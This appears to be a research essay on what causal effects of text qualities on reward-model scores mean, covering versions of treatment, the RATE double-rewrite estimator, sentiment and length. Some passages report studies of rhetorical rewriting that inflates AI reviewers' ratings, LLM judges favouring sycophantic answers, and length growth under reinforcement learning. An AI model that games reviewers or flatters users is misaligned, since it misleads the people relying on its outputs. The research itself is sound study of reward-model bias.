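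Spirtes and Scheines also give figures under which total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease. Suppose the probability of heart disease is 0.1 for a low total, 0.8 for a high one and 0.3 for a medium one, whether HDL or LDL is the high part. Setting the total to medium then gives a probability of 0.3. Its effect on another disease in their example, which depends on HDL alone, is still indeterminate. The two medium cases also have to agree exactly, which would be a strange coincidence if HDL and LDL worked separately, but is much less surprising if the body responds to the total itself. Methods for discovering causes from data normally assume that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax this assumption to allow for determinate totals.

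The philosopher James Woodward has a similar condition, realization independence. A high-level variable is a good cause of an outcome if its effect is the same whichever lower-level state realizes it. Woodward originally defined an ideal intervention as one that affects the outcome only through the cause. But changing total cholesterol means changing HDL or LDL, which affect the heart directly, so this definition would rule out every intervention on the total. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that Woodward revised the definition to allow effects through the components of the cause. Under the revised definition, an edit to a response's friendliness isn't ruled out merely because it affects reward through the words.

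Computer scientists have reached similar conditions while studying when a coarse causal model can replace a detailed one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) lets a modeller merge several detailed variables only if they "work the same way" under the interventions the model allows. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how each high-level intervention is carried out. For example, they might allow only diets that affect LDL and HDL to a comparable degree. Total cholesterol could then be a usable cause, as long as nobody applied the result to other diets.

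We could also guarantee realization independence by how we define the variable. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) constructs high-level variables by grouping detailed states that have the same effect. For a reward model, this would mean putting all the responses to a prompt that score 2 in one class and all those that score 3 in another. The version would never matter, but the resulting "quality" would just be the score. A claim about friendliness is informative only if we define friendliness without looking at the scores and its different versions still have the same effect on them.

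### Sums, averages and counts

Economists often use treatments that add up unlike things, such as years of schooling. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when the parts have different effects. Suppose a treatment is the sum of two parts, and one more unit of the first raises the outcome by 1 while one more unit of the second raises it by 2. The effect of raising the total by one unit depends on how the parts change, and it can fall outside the range from 1 to 2. Adding two units of the first part and removing one of the second has an effect of 2 − 2 = 0, while removing two units of the first and adding three of the second has an effect of −2 + 6 = 4. Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some distribution, usually unstated, over the ways of changing its parts.

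They are mainly interested in instrumental variables, a method that estimates a treatment's effect using an outside influence on the treatment. One famous study used people's quarter of birth to estimate how schooling affects wages. In a simulation with the two parts above, the outside influence pushed both parts equally, so the method gave 1.5, and would have done so whether the policy under discussion had an effect of 0 or 4.

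The ambiguity disappears under what Tsao and colleagues call proportional aggregation, where each part's effect is proportional to its weight in the total. In a plain sum, every part must then have the same effect per unit. For example, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise wages as much as an extra year of high school. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves a similar result for averages. If people may change the parts in any way, setting the average has a definite effect only if all the parts have equal effects. If they must shift every part by the same amount, the effect is always definite and equals the weighted average of the parts' effects.

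Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. In *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) show that an aggregate can appear harmful even if every part is beneficial. They study the time children spend on activities such as homework, music lessons and sport. Suppose that homework adds 5 points to a skill score and that music and sport add 1 point each. If the children with one activity all do homework, and those with two all do music and sport, the first group gains 5 points and the second gains 2. A second activity therefore seems to lower the score by 3 points, even though adding an activity never lowers any child's score. This happens because the comparison removes homework while adding music and sport. Caetano and colleagues call such comparisons incongruent. In their real data, incongruent comparisons made up at least 30 to 40 per cent of the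 weight in some of the estimated effects, and the estimates roughly doubled in size when the researchers excluded these comparisons. Measuring friendliness by counting friendly phrases could produce the same reversal.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that even the direction of causation between averaged variables can depend on which actions are available. Response qualities don't have this particular problem, because a response's score can't change its text.

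### What an ordinary estimate means

People often have to estimate effects without knowing who received which version. VanderWeele and Hernán ask what they have estimated when they do this.

In VanderWeele and Hernán's main example, a patient is assigned to surgery first and a surgeon second. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average effect across surgeons rather than each surgeon's own effect. So does a health service, because the best surgeon can't perform every operation. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that an ordinary estimate can supply this average. It compares the outcomes if everyone had surgery, each from the surgeon they would actually have got, with the outcomes if nobody had it. Researchers don't need to know who operated on whom, but they have to adjust for anything that affects both the treatment and its version, such as a health plan that influences whether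 people have surgery and which surgeon they see. In a randomised trial no such common causes exist.

This makes ordinary estimates meaningful, but only for the current mix of versions, as in the breastfeeding simulation. "Treatment is better than control" may be true on average even if some rarely used version of the control would work better than every version of the treatment.

With loneliness, as with obesity, the versions come first, since all sorts of circumstances can make a person lonely. For such cases VanderWeele and Hernán prove another theorem. Let K be the version, A the coarse treatment that groups versions together, and L the background characteristics. If people with the same background are comparable across versions, then

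Σ P(l) × ( E[Y | A=1, l] − E[Y | A=0, l] )
= Σ P(l) × ( Σ E[Y(k) | l] P(k | A=1, l) − Σ E[Y(k) | l] P(k | A=0, l) )

where the outer sums run over backgrounds l and the inner ones over versions k. The first line is what an analyst would ordinarily calculate, namely the difference between the groups at each background, averaged over backgrounds. The second line describes an imaginary trial. In one arm, each person receives a version drawn at random from those found among people with the same background and A = 1. In the other arm, the draw is from those with A = 0.

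They apply this to a study of 229 older adults in Chicago that measured loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80, and they called anyone above 35 lonely. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier depressive symptoms and other characteristics, the lonely people later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 4.85. If the adjustment was sufficient, 2.44 is the average difference between giving people a level of loneliness drawn from those above 35 and giving them one drawn from the rest. Nobody could realistically run a trial that did this, and if the real causes are unknown circumstances behind the loneliness score, it is hard to judge whether the researchers adjusted for the right things.

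In *Constructed measures and causal inference*, VanderWeele (2020) gives an example in which the versions mattered. Researchers followed 76,362 nurses and measured their social integration by adding up points for marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. The quarter with the highest totals had a 21 per cent lower rate of coronary heart disease than the quarter with the lowest. When the researchers examined the four items separately, they found evidence of an association only for religious services. Attending more than once a week was associated with an 18 per cent lower rate, and the other items showed almost no association. These associations may still be confounded. Even if they aren't, the 21 per cent figure is no reason to expect that making more friends will prevent heart disease.

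### Redrawing a whole response

VanderWeele and Hernán wrote about people, but we can apply their second theorem to text. The version is the exact text of the response, the coarse treatment is a label such as "friendly", the background is the prompt, and the outcome is the score. The theorem then covers the simplest analysis of a reward model, which takes the mean score of the friendly responses to each prompt, subtracts the mean score of the other responses to that prompt, and averages these differences over the prompts.

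In epidemiology, the hardest assumption to defend is that nothing confounds the comparison between versions. It holds automatically here because only the prompt and the response can affect the score. VanderWeele shows that the label can be noisy as long as it adds no information about the outcome once we know the version and the background. The label meets this condition because it is not an input to the reward model. We still need overlap. If every response to a bereaved user is friendly, we have no unfriendly response to draw for that prompt.

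It matters that we compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose we have 100 responses to a thank-you message and 100 to a question about tax. Of the responses to the thank-you message, 90 are friendly and average 3, while the other 10 average 2. Of the responses to the tax question, 10 are friendly and average 1, while the other 90 average 0.5. If we pool the responses, friendly ones score 2.15 points more than the others on average. Within prompts, the differences are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The pooled difference is larger mostly because thank-you messages get both friendlier replies and higher scores. Training also leaves each prompt's overall score level arbitrary, and that arbitrary amount cancels only when we compare responses to the same prompt.

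The 0.75 is a real causal effect: the average gain from replacing a response with one drawn from the friendly responses to the same prompt, rather than from the unfriendly ones. A developer who plans to generate several drafts and keep a friendly one would want to know this number. But it isn't the effect of making a given response friendlier. If friendly answers to the tax question also tend to mention the filing deadline, then a friendly redraw is more likely to mention it too. The effect of redrawing is close to what *Text-Transport* calls a natural effect.

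To get closer to the effect of friendliness alone, we could compare only responses that also match in length, accuracy and so on. Lin and colleagues describe a tradeoff in doing this. The more fully we describe the rest of the text, the less we leave out that could bias the estimate, but the easier it becomes to tell from that description whether the response is friendly, so we find fewer friendly and unfriendly responses that match. And if friendliness has several versions, even perfect matching on everything else would still give us an average over them.

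### Three ways to be friendlier

Imagine an editor who makes responses friendlier and changes nothing else. The editor can add a greeting, which raises the score by 0.2, or praise the user's question, which raises it by 1.5. Softening a correction from "That's wrong" to "That's nearly right" lowers the score by 0.8. For simplicity, suppose these invented figures are the same for every response and each edit uses only one method.

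One team studies customer-service chats, where there is seldom much to correct. Half of its edits add a greeting, 40 per cent add praise and 10 per cent soften a correction. The average effect is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = +0.62

A second team studies feedback on students' mistakes. It adds a greeting in 30 per cent of its edits, praise in 10 per cent and a softer correction in 60 per cent:

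0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.27

The first team reports that the reward model rewards friendliness, and the second reports that the same model penalizes it. Neither team has made a mistake, and more data would only make them surer of their estimates, +0.62 and −0.27. The model treats customers and students identically in this example, though the teams might suspect otherwise if they compared results.

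The teams could agree on narrower claims. Adding a greeting or praise raises the score by between 0.2 and 1.5, whatever the mix of the two. Once softened corrections are included, whether the score rises or falls on average depends on the mix. An editor who only praises and softens has to use praise in about 35 per cent of edits for the average effect to be zero. The mix may change over time, because a language model trained on these scores would learn to favour praise. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) suggest presenting estimates for a range of plausible target effects. They were concerned with other kinds of variation, such as differences between repeated runs of a study, but their suggestion would suit these teams well.

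### Allowing for hidden versions

Often nobody has recorded the versions at all. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, propose a way to ask how far hidden versions could have distorted a result. They start with the difference in outcomes between people who come to the treatment naturally and people who naturally go without it, and calculate a lower limit L and an upper limit U on this difference that allow for confounding by people's backgrounds. They then introduce a number K for the bias due to versions. For each person, K compares the outcome when the treatment comes about naturally with the outcome if somebody had imposed it, does the same for going without the treatment, and subtracts the second gap from the first. Averaged over everyone, this gives

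L − K ≤ effect ≤ U − K

Knaeble and colleagues begin by asking whether putting causes birdies (scores of one under par) in golf. In their invented data for a short hole, 10 per cent of the golfers who putt on their second shot score a birdie or better, compared with 1 per cent of those who use an iron. Better golfers putt more often, but under their assumptions skill can't explain the whole difference, which still lies between 5 and 43 percentage points after accounting for it. However, golfers usually putt because their ball has landed on the green, sometimes close to the hole. The position of the ball is a version of "putting on the second shot", and a golfer told to putt from the rough wouldn't have the same advantage. Knaeble and colleagues consider a K of 5 points or more plausible, so putting may have no effect.

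They reason in the same way about marijuana and hard drugs. Among 6,605 people in an American survey, those who had used marijuana were 11.4 times as likely to have used hard drugs. After allowing for background differences, the gap in hard drug use is between 15 and 52 percentage points. They find a K of 15 or more plausible, since marijuana use may come with drinking or a run of misfortunes, so they don't conclude that marijuana is the cause. For a blinded vaccine trial they put K near zero, because people who don't know whether they have been vaccinated can't base their precautions on it.

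In all these cases, K has to come from judgement about the subject because the data can't supply it, and a reader who judges differently will reach a different conclusion. The formulas are for yes-or-no outcomes, but we can extend the idea to scores by defining K as the effect under the observed mix of versions minus the effect under the intended mix. If the first friendliness team wanted to apply its +0.62 to feedback on students' mistakes, K would be 0.62 − (−0.27) = 0.89, more than enough to reverse the sign. Scoring the versions would show the effect of each, but somebody would still have to find out or decide how often the people or language models writing the responses will greet, praise and soften.

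## Sentiment, changed by rewriting film reviews

Writing different versions of thousands of responses by hand would take far too long, so Reber and colleagues used a language model. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), has GPT-4o rewrite each response to flip one quality and then rewrite the result to flip the quality back. In one of their tests, the responses are film reviews from IMDB and the quality is sentiment. Although this ought to be an easy case, because most film reviews are plainly for or against the film, there are several ways to turn a negative review into a positive one, and RATE's estimate depends on which of them GPT-4o tends to use.

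### Rewriting a response twice

The simplest estimate of the effect of sentiment is the mean score of the positive reviews minus the mean score of the negative ones. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimate. It can mislead because the positive reviews may also be longer or better spelled.

Rewriting lets us compare each review with a changed copy of itself. Let Re(y, 1) be the text GPT-4o returns when asked to make response y positive, and Re(y, 0) the text it returns when asked to make y negative. With prompt x and reward model R, the single-rewrite estimate is

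positive review: R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
negative review: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y)

Each line subtracts the score of a negative text from the score of a positive one.

Although the instruction is to adjust the sentiment "but change *nothing* else", GPT-4o also corrects spelling, drops leftover HTML tags, tidies the formatting and makes the tone slightly more formal. The single-rewrite estimate therefore compares a person's original text with one that GPT-4o has cleaned up, and the cleanup may affect the score.

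RATE leaves the original out of the comparison. GPT-4o rewrites its own rewrite back to the original sentiment, and the estimate compares the two rewrites:

positive review: R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))
negative review: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Reber and colleagues illustrate this with a response that has the quality under study but also contains typos, and scores −7.6. The first rewrite removes both the quality and the typos, and scores −5.6. The second restores the quality but not the typos, and also scores −5.6. The estimated effect of the quality is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 if we compare the two rewrites. The typos lowered the original's score, and the quality had no effect on it.

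Averaging over the positive reviews gives the effect on the treated, which is how much the score depends on sentiment in reviews that are already positive. Averaging over the negative reviews gives the effect on the untreated. The average treatment effect weights these two effects by how common each kind of review is. The two can differ a lot, since making a positive review negative may lower a reward model's score more than making a negative review positive raises it.

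The paper's appendix has eight randomly chosen IMDB reviews with scores from ArmoRM, one of the reward models tested. We can work out the estimates for these. ArmoRM's scores are small numbers, here mostly between 0.07 and 0.11. The double-rewrite effect averages +0.0078 over the five positive reviews and +0.0069 over the three negative ones, so the overall average is

5/8 × 0.0078 + 3/8 × 0.0069 = +0.0075

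The single-rewrite average for the same eight reviews is +0.0038, about half as large, which shows how much the choice of estimator can matter. Eight reviews are far too few to show how ArmoRM treats sentiment in general, and in three of them the positive text scored lower than the negative one.

### Why the errors might cancel

Reber and colleagues justify the second rewrite by dividing a response's features into three groups. The first, W, is the quality we want to change. The second, Z, contains features that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language. The third, ξ, contains features that rewriting may also change, such as grammar, punctuation and word choice.

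They then make two assumptions. One is that the disturbed features follow the same distribution whichever way GPT-4o is changing the quality. If it fixes 90 per cent of typos when it makes a review positive, it also fixes 90 per cent when it makes one negative. The other is that the score is a sum of two parts:

R = S(x, W, Z) + T(x, ξ)

S depends on the prompt, the quality and the stable features, and T depends on the prompt and the disturbed features. Sentiment is allowed to interact with the topic but not with spelling.

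Under these assumptions, it's easy to see what happens to a positive review. Write ξ′ for the disturbed features after one rewrite and ξ″ for those after two. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

S(x, 1, z) + E[T(x, ξ″)] − S(x, 0, z) − E[T(x, ξ′)]

Because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the two T terms cancel, leaving the effect of the quality. An estimate from a single rewrite also includes T(x, ξ) − E[T(x, ξ′)], the gap between the original's style and GPT-4o's. In the typo example, this gap was −2.0.

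For a negative review, the same gap shifts the single-rewrite estimate in the opposite direction. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and equally untidy, the two errors cancel in the overall average, but the estimated effects on the treated and on the untreated are both wrong. If only the positive reviews are untidy, the overall average is wrong too.

By the paper's main theorem, RATE's estimates of all three effects are unbiased under these assumptions if the scores are bounded and the responses are an independent sample from a population containing both kinds. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so using four times as many reviews halves it.

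Either assumption can fail. Additivity would fail if, for example, unpolished reviews scored 2 when positive and 1 when negative, while polished versions scored 3 and 1.5. The effect of sentiment would then be 1 in the prose people wrote and 1.5 in GPT-4o's prose. RATE would give 1.5, because GPT-4o wrote both texts it compares.

The theorem also treats every rewrite as a fresh draw from the same distribution, although one text in each pair has been through GPT-4o once and the other twice. This would be a problem if changes built up over repeated rewriting. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) had language models rewrite scientific papers several times and other models review the results. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, the average rating was 0.29 points above the original after one round and 0.41 after two. This suggests that the number of rewrites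 can matter, though the result may not carry over to RATE. Both rounds in that study aimed to make the paper more impressive, whereas RATE's second rewrite reverses the first.

### Tests where the answer is known

We normally have no independent way to check an estimated effect, so Reber and colleagues constructed cases where the right answer is nearly obvious.

In one of them, the quality is whether a review begins with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. Typos were planted in the reviews that did begin with a vowel. One of these opens "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date what movie" and scores 0.0642. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Picture being asked by your date", which scores 0.0961, and then back to "Imagine being asked by your date", which scores 0.0950. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 0.032,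 while comparing the two rewrites gives a drop of 0.001. Averaged over the four such reviews in the appendix, the first comparison gives an effect of −0.018 and the second gives +0.0001.

Even these rewrites had flaws. GPT-4o corrected "In the tilte I write" to "In the title, I write", which still began with a vowel when it shouldn't have. In another review, it tidied the opening sentence but left dozens of typos in the rest. The estimates were still near zero because the two rewrites of each review shared these flaws.

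Another test replaces the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to tell whether a text is positive. This classifier is very accurate, so its score should hardly depend on length. Reber and colleagues drew eleven samples of 9,148 film reviews each. The samples ranged from one in which half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. In that last sample, comparing long reviews with short ones meant comparing positive reviews with negative ones. As length and sentiment became more closely linked, the naive estimate of length's effect on the score grew large, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

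A similar experiment used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity, and ArmoRM as the reward model. Across the samples, the share of complex responses that were also helpful rose from 50 to 100 per cent. Helpfulness should have a real effect on ArmoRM's score, and that effect should be the same however the sample is drawn. The naive estimate of the effect rose across the samples, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with the double-rewriting estimate varying less.

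These results are good evidence that RATE separates a quality from features that merely accompany it in a dataset, and that the second rewrite removes some of the distortion introduced by the first. They are much weaker evidence about versions. If the initial letter doesn't affect the score, no way of changing it does, so it doesn't matter which way GPT-4o uses. The helpfulness test involves a real effect, but it checks only that the estimate is steady. The estimate would be just as steady if GPT-4o always made responses helpful in one particular way, but it would then measure only the effect of that way.

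### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, three publicly available reward models that ranked highly on the RewardBench benchmark. Other researchers had built OffsetBias to correct several biases in FsfairX. Besides IMDB and HelpSteer, Reber and colleagues used ELI5, which contains plain-language answers to questions on Reddit, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an AI assistant. They reported effects in standard deviations so that they could compare reward models with different scales.

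The naive estimates often differed substantially from RATE's. For example, the naive method overstated how much FsfairX rewards length. OffsetBias had lost this preference but penalized complexity, whereas ArmoRM showed little of either bias. Estimates from single and double rewriting also differed clearly across several qualities and datasets, so the off-target changes affected results outside artificial tests too.

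Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about 60 dollars. GPT-4o received only the response, not the prompt. The missing prompt hardly matters for film reviews, where it is just a request to write one, but it could matter a great deal for a quality such as helpfulness.

### From "worst movie" to "best movie"

In one of the eight IMDB reviews, the reviewer claims to be kind in giving the film a 2 rather than a 1, then calls it "without a doubt the worst movie". When asked to make the review positive, GPT-4o replaced "worst" with "best" but left the rating alone, so the reviewer now calls the film the best while still presenting a 2 as generous. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.0876 to 0.0785, then rose to 0.0843 when GPT-4o restored "worst". RATE therefore estimates the effect of positive sentiment for this review as −0.0059.

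The positive text contradicts itself, so its lower score may be a penalty for the contradiction rather than for the positive sentiment. Changing the rating from 2 to 9 would have made the review coherent, but it would also have changed a second fact. GPT-4o's instruction to change nothing else discourages that edit, but doesn't specify whether a rating counts as part of a review's sentiment.

In another of the eight, the reviewer calls a film ridiculous and attacks anyone who praises the acting. GPT-4o's positive version calls the film amazing and attacks anyone who criticizes the acting. The rewrite reverses the opinion of the film but keeps the hostility towards other viewers. A third review mentions that the DVD seems to have missing scenes. After two rewrites, the DVD has "a unique flow" instead, and the review no longer mentions missing scenes.

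People also flip sentiment in many ways. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers online to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB reviews. They asked the workers to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes, and found eight common patterns in the edits. Some workers replaced or inserted adjectives. Others put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Some changed the rating, in one case from 3 stars to 8.

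Two workers edited each review, and Kaushik and colleagues compared where each worker had replaced or inserted words. Of all the places that at least one worker had changed, both had changed only about 25 per cent. The figure was 42 per cent for the shortest reviews and 16 per cent for the longest. A long review has more places to express the same opinion, so some of this disagreement may be harmless. But workers given the same text and instruction still produced noticeably different versions. Unlike GPT-4o, they were explicitly asked to keep the review coherent, which gave them a reason to fix a rating that no longer fitted.

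Outside film reviews, changing the sentiment of a response can easily change its facts. One HH-RLHF response lists what a criminal justice degree is able to do for a student. GPT-4o made it negative by replacing "able" with "unable", and ArmoRM's score dropped from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o reversed the change, the score rose to 0.109. The resulting estimate of +0.070 is about nine times the average for the eight film reviews. Most of it may well be a penalty for telling students something false or useless.

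Reber and colleagues recognize that sentiment isn't always well defined. One HH-RLHF response asks whether the user wants to fold clothes so that they are always the same size. After two rewrites it asks whether they should be "annoyingly the same size", because a neutral question has no sentiment to flip. They recommend checking for such cases and say that they use only datasets where the quality is consistently well defined, although their appendix still includes sentiment estimates for HH-RLHF. By their standard, each text should clearly have the quality or lack it. Most film reviews meet this standard. VanderWeele's definition of a well-defined intervention is stricter. The changed state must also determine the outcome, and knowing that a review is now positive doesn't tell us whether the rating is a 2 or a 9.

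### What the second rewrite leaves in the estimate

The second rewrite cancels the effect of changes that GPT-4o makes both when it makes a text positive and when it makes it negative. In several HH-RLHF examples, GPT-4o started its answer with "Certainly!" when making the response positive, and kept the word when making it negative again. The word's effect on the reward then drops out of the comparison, unless that effect is larger for a positive answer than for a negative one.

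Any change that GPT-4o makes in only one direction of rewriting stays in the estimate. Suppose that it adds two superlatives when it makes a review positive and none when it makes one negative, and that each superlative lowers the score by 0.1. The superlatives then contribute −0.2 to the estimate. If we count them as part of positive sentiment, this is correct, since they are part of how the review became positive. If we don't, the off-target changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the assumption about errors and makes the estimate 0.2 too low. The texts and scores are the same under both definitions of sentiment, so we can't find out which is right by doing more rewrites.

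GPT-4o does seem to have such habits. A mildly favourable review of the film *Such a Long Journey* praises the craft and the acting, complains about a jumble of subplots, and recommends the film to people interested in India. GPT-4o's negative version condemns the craft and the acting and keeps the complaint. When GPT-4o rewrites that version to be positive, the result is much more favourable than the original. It calls the film "beautifully crafted", describes the subplots as "a rich tapestry", and says everyone with an interest in India should see it.

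ArmoRM gave the original 0.1127, the negative version 0.0898 and the rave 0.1131, so the exaggeration made almost no difference here. It made a large difference for an HH-RLHF response about bouillabaisse, a fish soup. The response calls the soup a great example of its kind, though the dataset labeled it negative. GPT-4o's first rewrite called the soup "wonderful", and its rewrite of that version called it "disappointing". ArmoRM gave the original 0.1005, the first rewrite 0.1023 and the second 0.0506, so the effect is +0.002 with a single rewrite and +0.052 with a double rewrite.

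Here the second rewrite changed the degree of sentiment as well as removing errors of style. The single-rewrite estimate measures a step from mild approval to enthusiasm, while the double-rewrite estimate measures a step from disappointment to enthusiasm. By leaving out the original, RATE avoids comparing a person's prose with GPT-4o's, but it also discards the degree of sentiment that the person expressed. It estimates the effect of going from negative to positive sentiment as GPT-4o expresses them.

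Other language models probably exaggerate too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars to revise, along with an expert's comments on each. The students had revised the essays themselves before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and all three moved the essays in much the same direction. The models also roughly doubled both the positive and the negative emotional language.

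The shared direction helps RATE, because the second rewrite cancels stylistic changes that the model makes consistently. The emotional language is a problem, because if a model intensifies whichever sentiment it is expressing, the gap between positive and negative rewrites widens.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that features that should have stayed the same sometimes changed. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America wasn't ready.

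### The same instruction with another rewriter

If the rewriter's habits stay in the estimate, a different rewriter should produce a different estimate. The best evidence on this comes from Li and colleagues, who studied scientific papers rather than film reviews. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 120 submissions to a machine learning conference in opposite directions along six dimensions of style. For instance, one version emphasized the reported evidence and another played it down, while both were supposed to preserve the science. Five language models then rated the papers. Both versions were direct rewrites of the original, so any effect of rewriting itself should largely cancel, as it does in RATE.

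With a standard reviewing prompt, emphasizing the evidence rather than playing it down raised the average rating by 0.30 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and by 0.63 points when Opus 4.8 did. The papers, instructions and reviewers were the same, so the difference evidently came from how much each model emphasized the evidence, or how it did so. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading their estimates as the effect of a single linguistic feature.

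Statistical adjustment is another way to deal with off-target changes. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, change a feature by adjusting a language model's internal activity while it writes. They find that this is "rarely 'surgical'", since related features tend to shift too. To account for those shifts, they summarize each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare texts with similar embeddings. But a good embedding also captures whether the text has the target feature, so texts with and without the feature have too few close matches (overlap fails). They therefore remove from the embedding whatever the strength of the target feature can predict, and adjust only for the rest.

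In simulations, this procedure produced much better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding. But it has the same difficulty with superlatives as RATE. If superlatives always increase with positive sentiment, the procedure removes both from the embedding, so the analysis no longer adjusts for superlatives and their effect counts as an effect of sentiment. The procedure can separate the two only if one sometimes occurs without the other.

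### How far an instruction can define sentiment

Reber and colleagues regard some ambiguity as unavoidable. They see rewriting as having an advantage, because researchers can describe the change they want in ordinary language. If the results look wrong, researchers can read the rewrites, reword the instruction and try again, as Reber and colleagues did when GPT-4o kept answering questions it was supposed to rewrite. They also accept that judging whether a rewrite has changed the right thing is subjective.

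This is a reasonable answer to the objection that RATE's estimates are meaningless. The effect of rewriting with a fixed model, settings and instruction is well defined, more so than the effects most studies of obesity estimate, and anyone with the same tools can estimate it again.

It isn't enough to support the claim that a reward model rewards positive sentiment. The one-sentence instruction for film reviews didn't specify how GPT-4o should handle ratings, reservations and missing scenes. A longer instruction could, for example by requiring ratings to match the new opinion and reservations to stay in place, but it would define a narrower quality with its own effect. The comparison of GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 also suggests that the same instruction can define different interventions when different models carry it out. The description of the treatment should therefore include the rewriter,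 just as the description of an operation may need to include the surgeon.

Reading the rewrites helps, but errors are easy to miss. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tests whether language models notice when an edit alters what a passage claims. One edit changed "often" to "always" in "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek's model rejected this when it was the only change, but approved it inside a broader rewrite, calling it minor. Across four models, placing the edit inside a broader rewrite increased wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. A checklist greatly reduced these errors. Three of the models then approved at most one altered passage each, though the fourth still approved 19 out of 80. Human readers may do better, but they too will find it harder to check a rewrite in which GPT-4o has changed every sentence.

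We can also avoid some of the difficulty by comparing which response people and language models prefer in each rewritten pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewriting to produce pairs of responses that differed in one of five features, including sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. They preferred the more sycophantic response about half the time, while language models acting as judges preferred it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases.

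This disagreement is real whatever else the rewrites changed, because the people and the models judged the same texts. But to attribute it to sycophancy, we again need to know how the two texts in each pair differ. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the plain response says that research has shown exercise to be good for health, while the sycophantic one congratulates the user on an insightful question and doesn't mention the research. A person may prefer the plain response because it mentions evidence, rather than because they dislike the flattery in the other.

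## Length, by added information or by padding

A computer can count the words in a response exactly, but people may disagree about how positive or helpful it is. Length is therefore a test of whether precise measurement is enough to make a cause well defined.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg and gets the five-word response "Boil it for nine minutes." One editor changes it to "Boil it for nine minutes for a firm yolk or six for a soft one, then cool it in cold water so it stops cooking." Another changes it to "When it comes to the question of how long to boil an egg, the answer is that you should boil it for nine full minutes." Both new responses have 25 words, but only the first adds information. "Set the length to 25 words" describes both edits, so it is ambiguous by VanderWeele's definition unless the reward model gives both responses the same score.

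Counting in other units wouldn't help. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters and other papers count tokens, but in either unit an editor can reach the same count by adding information or padding. Total cholesterol is similar, since the same total can consist of different amounts of LDL and HDL. But laboratories can measure LDL and HDL separately, while there is no agreed measure of how much of a response is information and how much is padding.

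### The early evidence

The claim that reward models favour length became prominent in 2023. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with reinforcement learning on three sets of preference data, and the responses got longer each time. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the rise in reward came with this growth, they compared scores before and after training among responses of similar length, in groups 20 tokens wide. The gain within these groups was only 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on a set of dialogues and 53 per cent on technical questions.

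They also trained a model using a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target, in place of the reward model. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred this model's responses to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained with the real reward model.

These results show that length and reward rose together, but not that the reward model rewarded length itself. A response that grows from 100 to 230 tokens has room for more facts, and the comparison within groups counts any reward for those facts as an effect of length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer output may be more informative. One of their comparisons suggests that how a response gets longer matters. When they generated eight responses with the starting model and kept the longest, the responses they kept averaged 141 tokens, but the judges preferred them only 48 per cent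 of the time. The model trained on the length formula did better with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the starting model pushed the trained model towards more descriptive writing.

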